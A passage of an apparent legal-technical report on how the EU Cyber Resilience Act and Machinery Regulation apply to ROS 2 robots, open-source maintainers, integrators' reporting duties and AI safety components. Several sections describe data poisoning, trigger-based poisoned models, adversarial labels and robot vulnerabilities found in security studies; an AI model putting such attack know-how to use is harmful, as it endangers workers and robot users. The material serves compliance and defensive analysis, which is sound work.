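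The cooperative shows how uncertain the legal position is. Nilsen asked whether the CRA's exemption for non-profits still holds if the money goes to maintainers who own the cooperative, because such payments could look like profits. The Eclipse Foundation's *Donations convert from steward to manufacturer?* page includes the question of whether payment for attestations can turn a steward into a manufacturer. The answer is probably no, because selling a statement about software that stays free resembles selling training in how to use it, which the Commission's draft guidance allows.

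It is also unclear whether one attestation could serve every company that uses a component. If it could, each robot maker would have a reason to wait for a competitor to pay for it. If every buyer needed its own, maintainers would receive more money but would also face much of the repeated paperwork that attestations are meant to prevent.

Open-source groups disagree about who should sign attestations. An Eclipse Foundation proposal would let stewards write them. Neag warns in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance* that self-attestation by projects or stewards could bring back the liability pressure that legislators removed from the CRA. If the volunteer signs a statement that the planner rejects malformed messages, and this turns out to be false, the open-source licence may not protect them. It disclaims warranties for the code, but may not cover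 a separate signed statement that the robot maker relied on. The volunteer would not face this risk if the robot maker commissioned an assessment from a testing company instead.

### ROS 2

The Open Source Robotics Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts ROS 2, does not appear to have declared itself a steward, as Red Hat has for Ansible, so its status has to be inferred from the definition. The definition fits it well because the foundation is a legal person, supports specific open-source software over the long term, and gives ROS 2 away. In 2024 it founded the Open Source Robotics Alliance, whose member companies pay fees and help to govern the project. Under recital 19, regular payments from companies that build ROS 2 into their products are a sign that it is intended for commercial use. Open Robotics' *REP 2006*, the project's policy for reporting vulnerabilities, mentions that a growing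 number of companies bring ROS-based products to market.

The ROS 2 project already does some of what Article 24 requires. People who find a vulnerability can write to a private list of security officers. According to the announcement *ROS 2 Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project's own Security Working Group wrote the disclosure policy, so this is one of the cases Rybczynska describes, and the foundation could presumably adopt the text as its own. However, the policy is older than the CRA and would probably need additions on secure development and on voluntary reports to European authorities.

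The foundation would have to report a severe attack on its build servers, because they compile ROS 2 releases. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would be weaker if its own staff took less part in development. Companies and volunteers contribute much of the code.

*REP 2006* does not cover the volunteer's planner, because it applies only to a defined set of common packages. For other packages, the working group offers to help find the right person to contact on a "best-effort basis". The foundation's servers also compile and distribute packages by outside developers, which could count as hosting software. That alone would hardly make the foundation the planner's steward, because the foundation does not ensure that the planner survives if the volunteer stops working on it.

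Robot developers discussed the Commission's original proposal for the CRA in a ROS forum thread called *EU Cybersecurity regulation might make developing open-source software more difficult*. The person who started the thread feared that selling support or accepting sponsorship would force developers to obtain a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. This person thought Open Robotics could manage that for the core of ROS, but hundreds of individuals and small research teams could not. The final law removed most of this danger for people who give their software away. Stewards are not allowed to use the CE mark for the software they support.

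Another developer expected robot makers to choose commercial packages with security guarantees over ROS, even if those packages were less secure, because reviewing every open component would cost too much. The developer thought that "a legal entity that distributes ROS 2 with security guarantees" would probably become necessary. The concern remains under the final law, since robot makers still have to check the components they build in. A contributor from Alias Robotics, a robot security company that offers such assessments, welcomed the proposal but saw little use in a CE mark for ROS 2 itself, because the robot maker would have to assess the software again for its own application.

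Canonical, the publisher of Ubuntu Linux, is something close to that legal entity. Its *Security vulnerability audits in ROS ESM* describes a service in which it maintains ROS packages and fixes reported critical vulnerabilities in as little as 24 hours. Because Canonical charges companies for this service through its Ubuntu Pro subscription, it is probably the manufacturer of the packages it supplies, with much heavier duties than the foundation has for the free originals.

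### Packages without a steward

ROS 2 is unusual in having a foundation behind it. *Can security attestations deliver on their promise to simplify due diligence*, a talk abstract from FOSDEM, the yearly open-source conference in Brussels, criticises the assumption that most projects have a steward. In JavaScript and Rust alone, hundreds of thousands of widely used packages have none. Nilsen describes the same situation for Perl, where individual maintainers publish their own packages and the volunteers who run the archive only host them. For such packages, including the volunteer's planner, nobody upstream has to answer a security report or repair the flaw.

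Bursell replies that it is "absolutely fine" for a project to have no steward. In his view, maintainers have no legal or moral obligation to help the companies that use their work. A participant on the ORC group's mailing list points to a presentation that reaches the same legal conclusion, that a project used by many manufacturers has no role under the CRA if its development is decentralised and it has no steward.

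According to recitals 21 and 34, robot makers must check open-source components even if nobody placed them on the market, and their duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole robot. Attestations could make these checks easier even without a steward, because a group of robot makers could commission an attestation for the planner.

This answers the part of the objection about responsibility, because an authority can always turn to the robot maker. It does less to get flaws fixed. If the volunteer stops maintaining the planner, each robot maker that uses it has to find someone who understands the code, and several may correct the same flaw separately.

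## What the robot maker owes for components it did not write

The integrator is responsible for the security of the whole robot, including the components other people wrote. Under the European Commission's final guidance, as Orrick reports, a firm that builds an open-source component into its product does not become responsible for that component's own compliance with the CRA. The volunteer's planner does not need a CE mark or technical file, but the integrator has to show that the robot is secure with the planner inside it.

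These duties come from Article 13 of the CRA (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) and apply to robots first supplied from 11 December 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026), in *24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, puts the maximum fine under the CRA at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The risk assessment

The integrator must assess the robot's cybersecurity risks in writing before selling it, and keep the assessment up to date afterwards. The assessment must cover how, where and for how long customers will use the robot, and what an attack could do to people's health and safety. In a warehouse where visitors' phones share a network with the robots, the integrator has to consider what a stranger on that network could make the arm do. The same planner would need much less attention in an arm that works behind a locked fence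 without a network connection.

According to Orrick, a firm's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs do not determine whether a risk is acceptable under the final guidance. If the available measures do not reduce a risk enough, the firm may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For example, an integrator that cannot keep strangers from sending ROS 2 commands over a shared network might have to remove remote control or sell the robot only for use on closed networks.

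These rules also apply to a robot designed in 2024 if the integrator still sells it in 2028. The integrator can keep the old design if the assessment shows that the existing protection is good enough. It may also reuse one assessment for several similar models, although the Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the guidance leaves the conditions for this unclear.

### Due diligence on a component

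Article 13(5) requires the integrator to "exercise due diligence" so that other people's components, free ones included, do not compromise the robot's security. Recital 34 suggests four checks. Depending on the risk, the integrator should make one or more of them:

- Has the component's manufacturer shown that it complies with the CRA, for instance with a CE mark?
- Does the component receive regular security updates?
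- Do public vulnerability databases list flaws in it?
- Does it pass additional security tests?

Free components will normally have no CE mark. In early 2028, paid components will often lack one too, because their makers sold them before the CRA applied. Under Recital 35, integrators should rely on other checks in that case.

Linux has a long update history and many entries in vulnerability databases, so the integrator's main task is to find out which of the listed flaws an attacker could use in this robot. The planner has few users, so a lack of database entries may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws. The integrator would have to do its own tests on the planner, for example by sending it malformed messages and impossible coordinates. It should also find out whether the volunteer has finished the package or abandoned it, since the latest release is three years old.

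Annex I of the CRA requires products to go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", and under recital 38 this applies to each individual unit. A robot that has been in the integrator's storeroom for four months therefore needs the security updates released in that time before delivery.

The integrator must keep checking components after the sale. Under the final guidance, it must regularly review whether new threats call for different tests, not just repeat the same ones at intervals. For example, if researchers publish a new kind of attack on robot messaging, the integrator has to consider whether its tests would detect it.

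### Due diligence on model weights

Nobody can tell what a VLA will do by reading its weights line by line. The CRA offers little help with this. As Mayoral-Vilches (2026) points out in *Certifying Ghosts*, it mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the AI Act and does not contain the words "machine learning". If weights are not software, they may not be a "component" in the CRA's sense, and Article 13(5) would not strictly cover them. That would not help the integrator much, because its risk assessment has to cover the whole robot.

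Recital 51 names two attacks that the risk assessment of a high-risk AI system should consider. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data. In an adversarial attack, the attacker gives the trained model an input designed to mislead it, such as an altered label on a parcel. A careful integrator would consider both even if its robot is not high-risk, because they are foreseeable ways to take control of a robot that runs a VLA.

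The checks in recital 34 do not work well for model weights. A vulnerability database may list flaws in the program that loads and runs the model, but it is unlikely to list a model's tendency to make a robot swing towards people in yellow vests. The update history is not very informative either, because replacing a model with a newly trained one changes its behaviour in all situations, for better or worse.

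That leaves testing, which cannot rule out rare failures. If the robot makes 10,000 test picks without a dangerous movement, the integrator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 2,000 picks a day, the robot could still make a dangerous movement every second day. This bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A poisoned model can behave perfectly until an object chosen by the attacker comes into view.

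Due diligence on a VLA would therefore have to rest partly on checks beyond the model's test results. The integrator can download the weights directly from the publisher and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. It can record the base model and training data, as far as the publisher discloses them. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when a computer opens the file, so the integrator should insist on a format that holds only numbers. After fine-tuning the model, the integrator has to repeat its tests, because the publisher's results no longer apply to the model in the robot.

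The most valuable measure is probably a separate, simple program that limits the arm's speed and reach whatever the model predicts, because it works even if the robot maker does not know what the weights contain. Restricting who can give the robot instructions helps for the same reason, although it does nothing against a misleading label.

### The list of components

Integrators cannot fix a flaw in a package if they don't know their robots contain it. The CRA therefore requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in the robot's software. Under Annex I, the list only has to cover the top-level dependencies, the packages that the integrator chose directly. It would include the planner but might omit a geometry library that the planner uses. If someone then finds a flaw in that library, the integrator could search the list, find nothing and wrongly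 conclude that its robots are safe.

*Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Alden, 2025) reports a 2025 conference panel on which Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation said that the CRA leaves open exactly what a software bill of materials (SBOM) must contain. US, German and Japanese agencies have published different definitions. The European Commission may specify a format but does not have to. Stewart advised companies to create a new SBOM with every security update, because otherwise they cannot work out which software a particular robot was running when something went wrong.

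The integrator does not have to publish its SBOM, but authorities can ask for it, including for studies of how heavily the EU depends on particular open-source components.

It is doubtful whether the list must include model weights, since the CRA's definition covers components of a product's "software elements". Stewart also worried that the CRA does not cover the relationship between datasets and trained models. An integrator would be wise to list the weights anyway, because if the publisher withdraws a model over poisoned training data, the integrator will need to know which robots use it.

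### Years of free updates

The volunteer can stop maintaining the planner at any time, but the integrator must handle vulnerabilities in the robot and its components throughout the *support period*. This period must reflect how long customers can be expected to use the robot, and it must be at least five years unless the robot's expected life is shorter. If warehouse robots typically run for ten years, they need more than five years of support.

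When the integrator sets the support period, it may consider how long others will support the robot's core components, but the period cannot be shorter than the five-year minimum. If the ROS project stops supporting the robot's ROS 2 release two years after the sale, the integrator must cover at least three more years by repairing flaws itself, paying a company such as Canonical to do it, or moving the robots to a newer release. Each option costs money, which the integrator has to include when it prices the robot.

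Annex I requires manufacturers to deliver security updates to users without delay and free of charge, with an explanation. The manufacturer of a tailor-made product can agree otherwise on price with a business customer. An integrator might therefore charge for updates to a robot it builds for one particular warehouse, but not for updates to a standard model. Every update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Manufacturers must also show buyers the month and year in which support ends.

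If the integrator goes out of business, it has to warn the authorities and, as far as it can, the robots' users. After that, the CRA doesn't require anyone to provide updates for the robots.

### Telling the maintainer and sharing the repair

When a robot maker finds a flaw in a component, Article 13(6) of the CRA requires it to tell whoever maintains the component, repair the flaw and share any repair it has written. Companies have often demanded security fixes from open-source projects, as Alden notes, but the CRA makes the companies responsible for the fixing. Even specialists have missed the duty to share. Rybczynska told the conference that companies could keep their repairs to themselves, and Alden's article carries a correction.

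The duty to report applies to flaws in the component itself. An integrator that left the robot's messaging open to strangers does not have to report that mistake to the ROS 2 project.

OSADL noted in July 2026 that, read literally, Article 13(6) would oblige companies to report flaws that the maintainer already knows about. The final guidance resolves this problem, according to *European Commission finalises guidance* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Integrators need not report a flaw if they can confirm that the maintainer knows about it, if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if they no longer rely on the original maintainer for new versions and fixes. Where a project has its own procedure for security reports, such as ROS 2's private list of security officers, integrators should follow it.

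The exception for known flaws works well once a flaw is public. But maintainers often keep reports secret until they have a fix, so a second integrator cannot tell that the first has already reported the flaw. A volunteer maintainer could still receive forty private messages about the same flaw.

The exception for companies that no longer rely on the maintainer could leave other robots at risk. Suppose an integrator copied the planner two years ago and has developed it separately since. If the integrator finds a flaw that also exists in the original, it may say nothing to the maintainer, and every other robot with the planner stays vulnerable until someone else discovers the flaw. The exception saves companies little work, since an engineer could write to the volunteer in a few minutes.

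The volunteer does not have to accept a repair and may have good reasons to refuse it, for instance if it slows the planner down on other robots. If the volunteer refuses, the integrator has to keep its own version of the planner and reapply the repair to each new release. When the moderator of Alden's panel asked whether this would split open-source software into many separately repaired versions, Rybczynska agreed that it could, but she saw a chance for companies to reduce their dependencies and choose projects with good security policies. Keeping private versions costs an organisation an average of $258,000 in labour per release cycle, according to a 2026 industry report summarised in daily.dev's *CRA Compliance*.

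### When a flaw must go to the authorities

The robot maker must report a vulnerability to the authorities only if someone is actively exploiting it. This means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher who breaks into her own robot does not trigger the duty. The robot maker must also report severe security incidents, such as a break-in at its update server.

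The duty to notify is less clear for flaws in widely used components. Criminals may exploit a Linux flaw on web servers without attacking any robots. Read literally, Article 14 could still require the integrator to notify, because its robot contains the flaw and someone has exploited it in "a system". Under the final guidance, according to Addleshaw Goddard, the integrator must notify only if attackers can exploit the flaw in its own product and have done so. Otherwise notification is voluntary, though the integrator still has to deal with the flaw.

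The narrower reading is sensible, because otherwise every company that sells a Linux device would have to report the same flaw at the same time. But the guidance does not bind the courts, and it makes the duty to report depend on what the integrator learns about its own robots. If the robots keep no record of who sent them commands, the integrator will rarely have reliable evidence of an attack. Annex I partly addresses this by requiring products to record relevant internal activity where the risk assessment calls for it, but users can switch the recording off.

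The reporting period starts when the integrator becomes aware of the exploitation. Under the final guidance, according to Jones Day, this happens when a first assessment gives the integrator "a reasonable degree of certainty". Unusual network traffic alone is not enough, according to the chip maker Microchip's *In Case of Incident*. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the first hint can come from anywhere, including a customer's complaint or a news report. An integrator therefore needs someone who reads such complaints and can recognise when they point to an attack.

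### From the first email to a patched fleet

Suppose that on Monday, 5 March 2029, a researcher writes to the security contact that the CRA requires the integrator to have. She reports that a malformed message makes the planner ignore obstacles and move the arm as if the aisle were empty. Anyone on the robot's network could send it. The integrator searches its SBOMs and finds the affected version in 800 robots, 200 of which it sold before 11 December 2027.

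Nobody appears to have attacked a robot, so the integrator does not have to notify the authorities, though it may. It writes privately to the volunteer, and its engineers start work on a fix, which they send to the volunteer on 13 March. The same day, a warehouse company complains that an arm has swung through a shelf. The engineers check the robot's logs, and at 10:00 on Wednesday, 14 March, they are reasonably certain that an intruder used the flaw.

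- **Thursday, 15 March, 10:00:** The early warning is due. It reports the exploited vulnerability and lists the Member States where the integrator knows that the robot is on sale.
- **Saturday, 17 March, 10:00:** The full notification is due, 72 hours after the integrator became aware. It describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the integrator and its customers can do about them.
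- **Tuesday, 20 March:** The integrator releases the update.
- **Tuesday, 3 April:** The final report is due, 14 days after the update became available. It covers the flaw's severity and impact, the repair, and anything the integrator knows about the attacker.

The integrator's reports go to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where it has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The CSIRT passes them to its counterparts in the other countries where the robot is on sale, but it may delay this on security grounds, for instance if the details could help other attackers before a fix is available. Notifying the authorities does not in itself increase the integrator's liability. Micro and small enterprises face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

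The integrator must also tell affected customers about the vulnerability and how they can protect themselves, for example by moving the robots to a separate network until the update is ready. The CRA sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the integrator does not inform customers in good time, the CSIRT may do so itself.

Before releasing the update, the engineers have to make sure that the repaired planner still works fast enough, because a planner that reacts late is also dangerous. The customers then have to install the update. Once it is out, ENISA, in agreement with the integrator, adds the flaw to the European vulnerability database, where other firms that check the planner can find it.

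If the intruder had instead broken into the integrator's update server and been able to put malicious code into the robots, that would have been a severe incident, and the final report would be due within a month of the full notification.

If someone attacks the 200 older robots, the integrator must notify the authorities and warn the customers, but the CRA does not require it to repair the robots unless someone has substantially modified them since the Act took full effect. Even then, the Cybersecurity Coalition reports that only the modified part has to comply under the final guidance. Leaving the robots unrepaired would still be a considerable risk, because the integrator may have to compensate anyone they injure.

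| Situation | Notify the authorities? | Tell the maintainer? | Repair the robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the planner, no known attack | No, but it may | Yes, unless the maintainer already knows | Yes |
| Attackers use a Linux flaw elsewhere, but not against the robot | No, under the guidance | Yes, unless the maintainer already knows | Yes, if it puts the robot at risk |
| Attackers use the planner's flaw against the robot | Yes | Yes, unless the maintainer already knows | Yes |
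| The same attack, but the planner has no maintainer | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same attack on a robot from before 11 December 2027 | Yes | No | Not under the CRA, unless substantially modified |
| The same attack after the support period | Yes | Probably not | Not under the CRA |

The last row follows from the final guidance, under which the duty to notify continues after the support period ends. The integrator may therefore have to report attacks on a fifteen-year-old robot that it no longer has to repair.

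### What researchers found in real robots

Several published studies of robot security come from Alias Robotics, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that robots are insecure. It also develops CAI, the AI security tool it used in the tests described here.

One of the robots was Hookii's Neomow, a robotic lawn mower that runs ROS 2 on Linux, much like the warehouse robot. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave the tool only the product's name and had it search for vulnerabilities under a human operator's supervision. It found nine, four of which the researchers rated critical.

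The flaws the researchers describe in detail did not come from ROS 2. Hookii had left a developer service open, without a password, to anyone on the mower's local network. All the mowers shared one login for Hookii's message server, which still had its default administrator password. By combining these weaknesses, the researchers could see 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. The mowers also transmitted their position unencrypted every 30 seconds, and the one the researchers examined stored 3D maps of the property where it worked.

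The default password is a borderline case because it came with another supplier's software, but Hookii ran the server and could have changed the password. Hookii could have found these problems by testing its finished product. Neither thorough checks on ROS 2 nor a complete SBOM would have revealed any of them.

The researchers also noticed that at least one outside client had downloaded about 725 megabytes from the server over 49 days. If the client was an intruder, a manufacturer that discovered this today might have to report it as a severe incident. An incident is severe if it can compromise the confidentiality of sensitive or important data, which could include maps of people's gardens together with the mowers' positions.

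The same study also covered a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and found 38 vulnerabilities across the three products. The exoskeleton and the window cleaner both accepted Bluetooth commands without checking who sent them. The researchers warn that a stranger within range could switch off the suction that holds the window cleaner to the glass.

In earlier work from the same firm, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. They report that humanoids have the same weaknesses as earlier consumer robots, including passwords built into the software, unencrypted data transmission and firmware without a digital signature, so the robot cannot verify who wrote an update. These weaknesses, too, mostly result from the manufacturer's own decisions.

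Robots can also inherit flaws from open-source software. SROS 2 is a set of tools for encrypting ROS 2 messages and controlling who may send them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite two studies of it. In one, Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in its architecture. A robot maker that used SROS 2 correctly would still inherit these, and could hardly fix them without the project's help. In the other, Sakib and colleagues showed that attackers who tamper with the software supply chain can steal SROS 2 keys and take control of an autonomous vehicle.

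The duty to share a repair matters far more for the SROS 2 flaws than for the Hookii flaws, because dozens of firms may need the same SROS 2 repair. The manufacturer can address the Hookii flaws by itself, by changing a password or closing a service, and there is no maintainer to tell.

Robot vendors often leave known flaws unrepaired for years because securing robots is complex and expensive, according to a review that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite. In an earlier thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) surveyed developers who work with ROS, its industrial branch and the drone software PX4. He argues that robot vendors do not take responsibility for security and leave the burden to the factories that use their robots. The CRA is meant to end this practice.

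### How ready manufacturers are

Many manufacturers still wait for volunteers to fix flaws. On Alden's panel, Stewart cited a Linux Foundation survey in which 46% of manufacturers relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes. In the 2026 report that daily.dev summarises, the share was 51%, and 66% of the software ecosystem was unfamiliar with the CRA, up from 62% in 2025. These surveys cover software in general, not robotics, and the small increases may only reflect who answered. Still, from December 2027, a robot maker that waits for the volunteer who maintains the planner to act will break the law if the volunteer does nothing.

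AI could make this problem much worse. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches argues that the CRA rests on assumptions from a time when finding vulnerabilities was slow, skilled human work. He cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities in which the median time between a flaw's publication and a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. A robot can therefore pass every check on the day it is sold and become easy to attack a week later, even though nobody has changed it.

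The CRA requires the integrator to update its risk assessment, keep testing and repair flaws throughout the support period, so he overstates his case when he treats compliance as a certificate that the integrator obtains once. His point about speed is stronger, particularly for robots. An engineer can correct a line of code in an hour, but the integrator then has to test how the arm moves, and the warehouse has to stop the robots to install the update, while attackers face no such delays.

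The same AI tools can also help the integrator. If an outsider who knows only a mower's name can use one to find nine vulnerabilities, the manufacturer could have found them before the sale. As such tests become cheaper, authorities and courts may reasonably expect manufacturers to do more of them, and lack of expertise will become a weaker excuse for shipping an untested planner.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes going further and putting AI agents on the robots to detect and stop attacks as they happen. In his tests on a humanoid and a lawn mower, such an agent contained attacks that fully compromised the same robots when they had no agent. His firm develops this kind of defence, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. An integrator that installed such an agent would have to check it as carefully as the planner, because it can intervene while the robot is moving.

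## When an AI part counts as a safety component

The CRA deals with attacks, but a robot arm can also hit a worker without being attacked. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer usually checks for this danger itself. An outside expert must be involved only for certain products, including some AI parts that perform a safety function. The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act define "safety component" differently.

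The integrator could protect the warehouse worker in three ways:

- In the guarded robot, the VLA moves the arm. A separate certified monitor that uses no machine learning limits the arm's speed and stops it when someone comes close.
- In the learned-stop robot, a second trained model looks for people in the camera images and triggers the stop.
- In the unguarded robot, only the VLA's training keeps the arm away from people.

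### Two definitions

In Article 3(3) of the Machinery Regulation, the European Union defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software", that meets four conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Someone has placed it on the market independently, not just inside a finished machine.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's safety.
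- The machine could work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

A safety function carries out a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A laser scanner that stops the robot when someone enters the aisle meets all four conditions. The VLA does not, because its purpose is to move parcels and the robot could not work without it.

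Suppose a volunteer publishes a program that stops a robot when its scanner reports a person nearby. The volunteer earns nothing from it, so the supply is not commercial. The program therefore does not meet the market condition and is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. A company that sells the same program is the manufacturer of a safety component, and the program needs a CE mark. The regulation has no special rule for open-source software, so a company that gives such a program away to promote its robots cannot rely on the milder treatment it might get under the CRA.

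The AI Act's definition is broader. Under Article 3(14), as amended in July 2026, a component of a product or AI system qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people's health and safety, or property. It doesn't matter whether anyone sells the component separately or whether the machine could work without it.

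### Stated purpose and actual danger

An integrator might declare that its VLA only picks parcels. According to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, the provider determines an AI system's intended purpose, and a system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product. The new Article 6(1a) also excludes AI systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of things like automation, convenience or quality control.

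However, Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for AI systems whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. The integrator's description therefore determines only whether the VLA has a safety function. If a wrong prediction can break a worker's wrist, the VLA still counts as a safety component, regardless of its documented purpose.

The amendment leaves open whether to judge the danger with the robot's other protections in place. In the guarded robot, a wrong prediction leads to a stop, so the VLA's failure arguably endangers nobody. But a monitor can fail too, and the definition refers to the component's failure without mentioning guards. Taking guards into account still seems the better reading. Almost any AI that moves a machine would be dangerous without them, so ignoring them would undo the narrowing that recital 7 describes. It would also remove a good reason to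 install an independent monitor.

This dispute matters less for robots because, under Article 6(1), an AI safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. An assessment that concerns only the robot's Wi-Fi radio does not count, because Article 6(1c) excludes assessments required solely for risks other than health and safety. The guarded robot needs no third-party assessment as a machine, so its VLA would probably not be high-risk even if it were a safety component.

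Machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct rules in July, and Article 2(2) now lists the few provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machines. The list includes Article 6(1) but not 6(1a) or 6(1b), so, read literally, neither the exclusion nor its exception would apply to robots. A court would probably apply both, because Article 2(2) concerns systems already classified as high-risk, and 6(1a) and 6(1b) help decide which systems are high-risk.

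### Which parts need an independent assessment

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products subject to stricter assessment, and robots as such are not on it. For an unlisted machine, the manufacturer itself examines the design, draws up the documentation and declares that the machine complies.

A notified body must always take part in assessing products in Part A of the list. It can examine a specimen of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect each unit. Part A includes "safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems. Manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise,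 they also need a notified body.

| Part of the robot | Place in Annex I | Who must assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner bought as a safety device | Part B, point 15 | Its maker, alone if harmonised standards cover everything, otherwise with a notified body |
| Stop logic without machine learning, written by the integrator | Not listed | The integrator alone |
| Learned person detector, sold separately | Part A, point 5, or Part B, point 15 | Its maker, probably with a notified body in either case |
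| Learned person detector, built by the integrator from free weights | Part A, point 6, or not listed | The integrator, with a notified body or alone |
| VLA that only moves parcels | Not listed | The integrator alone, as part of the robot |

The two uncertain rows depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define. Most models in machines stop learning before the machine is sold. Intertek (2025) argues that these models are covered because their unpredictability comes from training, whether or not the training continues. Intertek sells testing and AI assurance, so it gains from this reading.

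Other parts of the regulation suggest that frozen models fall outside Part A. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards that arise over the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and recital 32 similarly refers to future changes. A frozen model does not evolve after the sale. But one reason for putting a product in Part A is that the methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are still uncertain, which is also true of frozen models. The words "fully or partially" suggest that legislators wanted a wide category.

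The dispute over "self-evolving" matters most for integrators that use free model weights. A company that sells a learned detector will probably need a notified body either way, because existing standards for person-detecting devices mainly cover light curtains, laser scanners and conventional cameras. An integrator that builds the same detector into its own robot needs one only if "self-evolving" includes frozen models. Otherwise, it can use a downloaded model to control the emergency stop and assess the robot without a notified body.

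Four manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone the AI provisions until at least 24 months after official guidance on them is complete, according to *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* by IBF Solutions, a company that sells software for CE marking. They argued that the meaning of the two Part A entries was unsettled. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. It interprets the rules as requiring a notified body to assess machinery that uses AI as part of a safety function. The associations dropped the AI request from their updated paper in early 2026 without giving reasons.

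The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery takes a narrower view than ETUC of what notified bodies have to assess. Its *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) state that, for machines with built-in learning systems, the assessment covers only those systems. A notified body would examine the detector in the learned-stop robot but not the VLA beside it, even though the detector is meant to catch the VLA's mistakes. The integrator has to assess how the two interact.

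Official guidance on this question will probably not arrive before the regulation applies in January. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and on software as a safety component. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group endorsed guidance chapters on four other subjects in November, including protection against corruption, but the drafters had not agreed on the AI chapter. The official guidance will not be binding, so a notified body and an integrator could disagree about whether the integrator needs a notified body.

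The Commission can add, remove or move categories on the list through delegated acts, and it has commissioned an analysis of accident data. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that participants asked the researchers to find out in each case whether the machine was at fault. This may be hard to establish for a robot that runs a VLA.

### What the control system must withstand

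Every robot must meet the essential requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, whether or not it is on the list. Under section 1.2.1, faults in the control system must not create hazards, the robot must be able to stop once someone gives the stop command, and nothing it holds may fall or be ejected. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, including while the robot is learning.

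Self-evolving systems designed to work with varying levels of autonomy must also not make the robot act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the robot at any time. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for it. The learned-stop robot would therefore need a log of when the detector reported a person and when it did not. Without it, an investigator could hardly tell whether the model failed to detect the worker or the brakes reacted too late.

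Section 1.1.9 covers corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate tampering. Connecting another device to the robot must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for safety, and the robot must collect evidence of changes to its software. Because the section covers data as well as software, the integrator must protect a weights file that the robot's safety depends on, whether or not model weights count as software. The robot must also be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and must keep for five years a record of the versions of safety software uploaded to it.

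Industry associations wanted to postpone these security rules until the CRA applies in full. They estimated that compliance would cost more than one million euros per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions. In April, the Commission expected no delay to the rules. European standards bodies planned to publish EN 50742, the standard on protection against corruption, in October 2026 and hoped that the Commission would cite it before January. Part B products can avoid assessment by a notified body only if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement, so even the maker of an ordinary laser scanner may need one until the Commission cites a suitable standard.

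### Software of unknown origin

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with whether protective functions work when needed, even if parts fail. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, requires evidence of how developers specified, wrote and tested safety software. Most free packages lack this evidence. Engineers call such packages SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance" or "pedigree".

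IEC 61508 offers three ways to use existing software in a safety function. The integrator can show that the developers followed the standard, that the same version has worked reliably under comparable conditions, or that a later assessment has filled the gaps in the evidence. All three are difficult for the volunteer's planner, which has few users and no documented development process. A later assessment could cost more than writing a small monitor from scratch. Linux has far more users, but it is so large and changes so often that the Linux Foundation's ELISA project has spent years working out how to justify its use in safety systems.

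Engineers therefore usually keep SOUP out of the safety function. Under IEC 61508, all software on a shared system has to meet the strictest level that applies to any of it, unless the developer can show that the parts are sufficiently independent. If the monitor runs on the same computer as Linux, ROS 2 and the planner, the integrator has to show that a crash in any of them cannot block the monitor. This is much easier to show with a separate safety controller. The planner's failure to notice forearms then causes some unnecessary stops in the warehouse but should not injure anyone, provided that the monitor detects people by other means.

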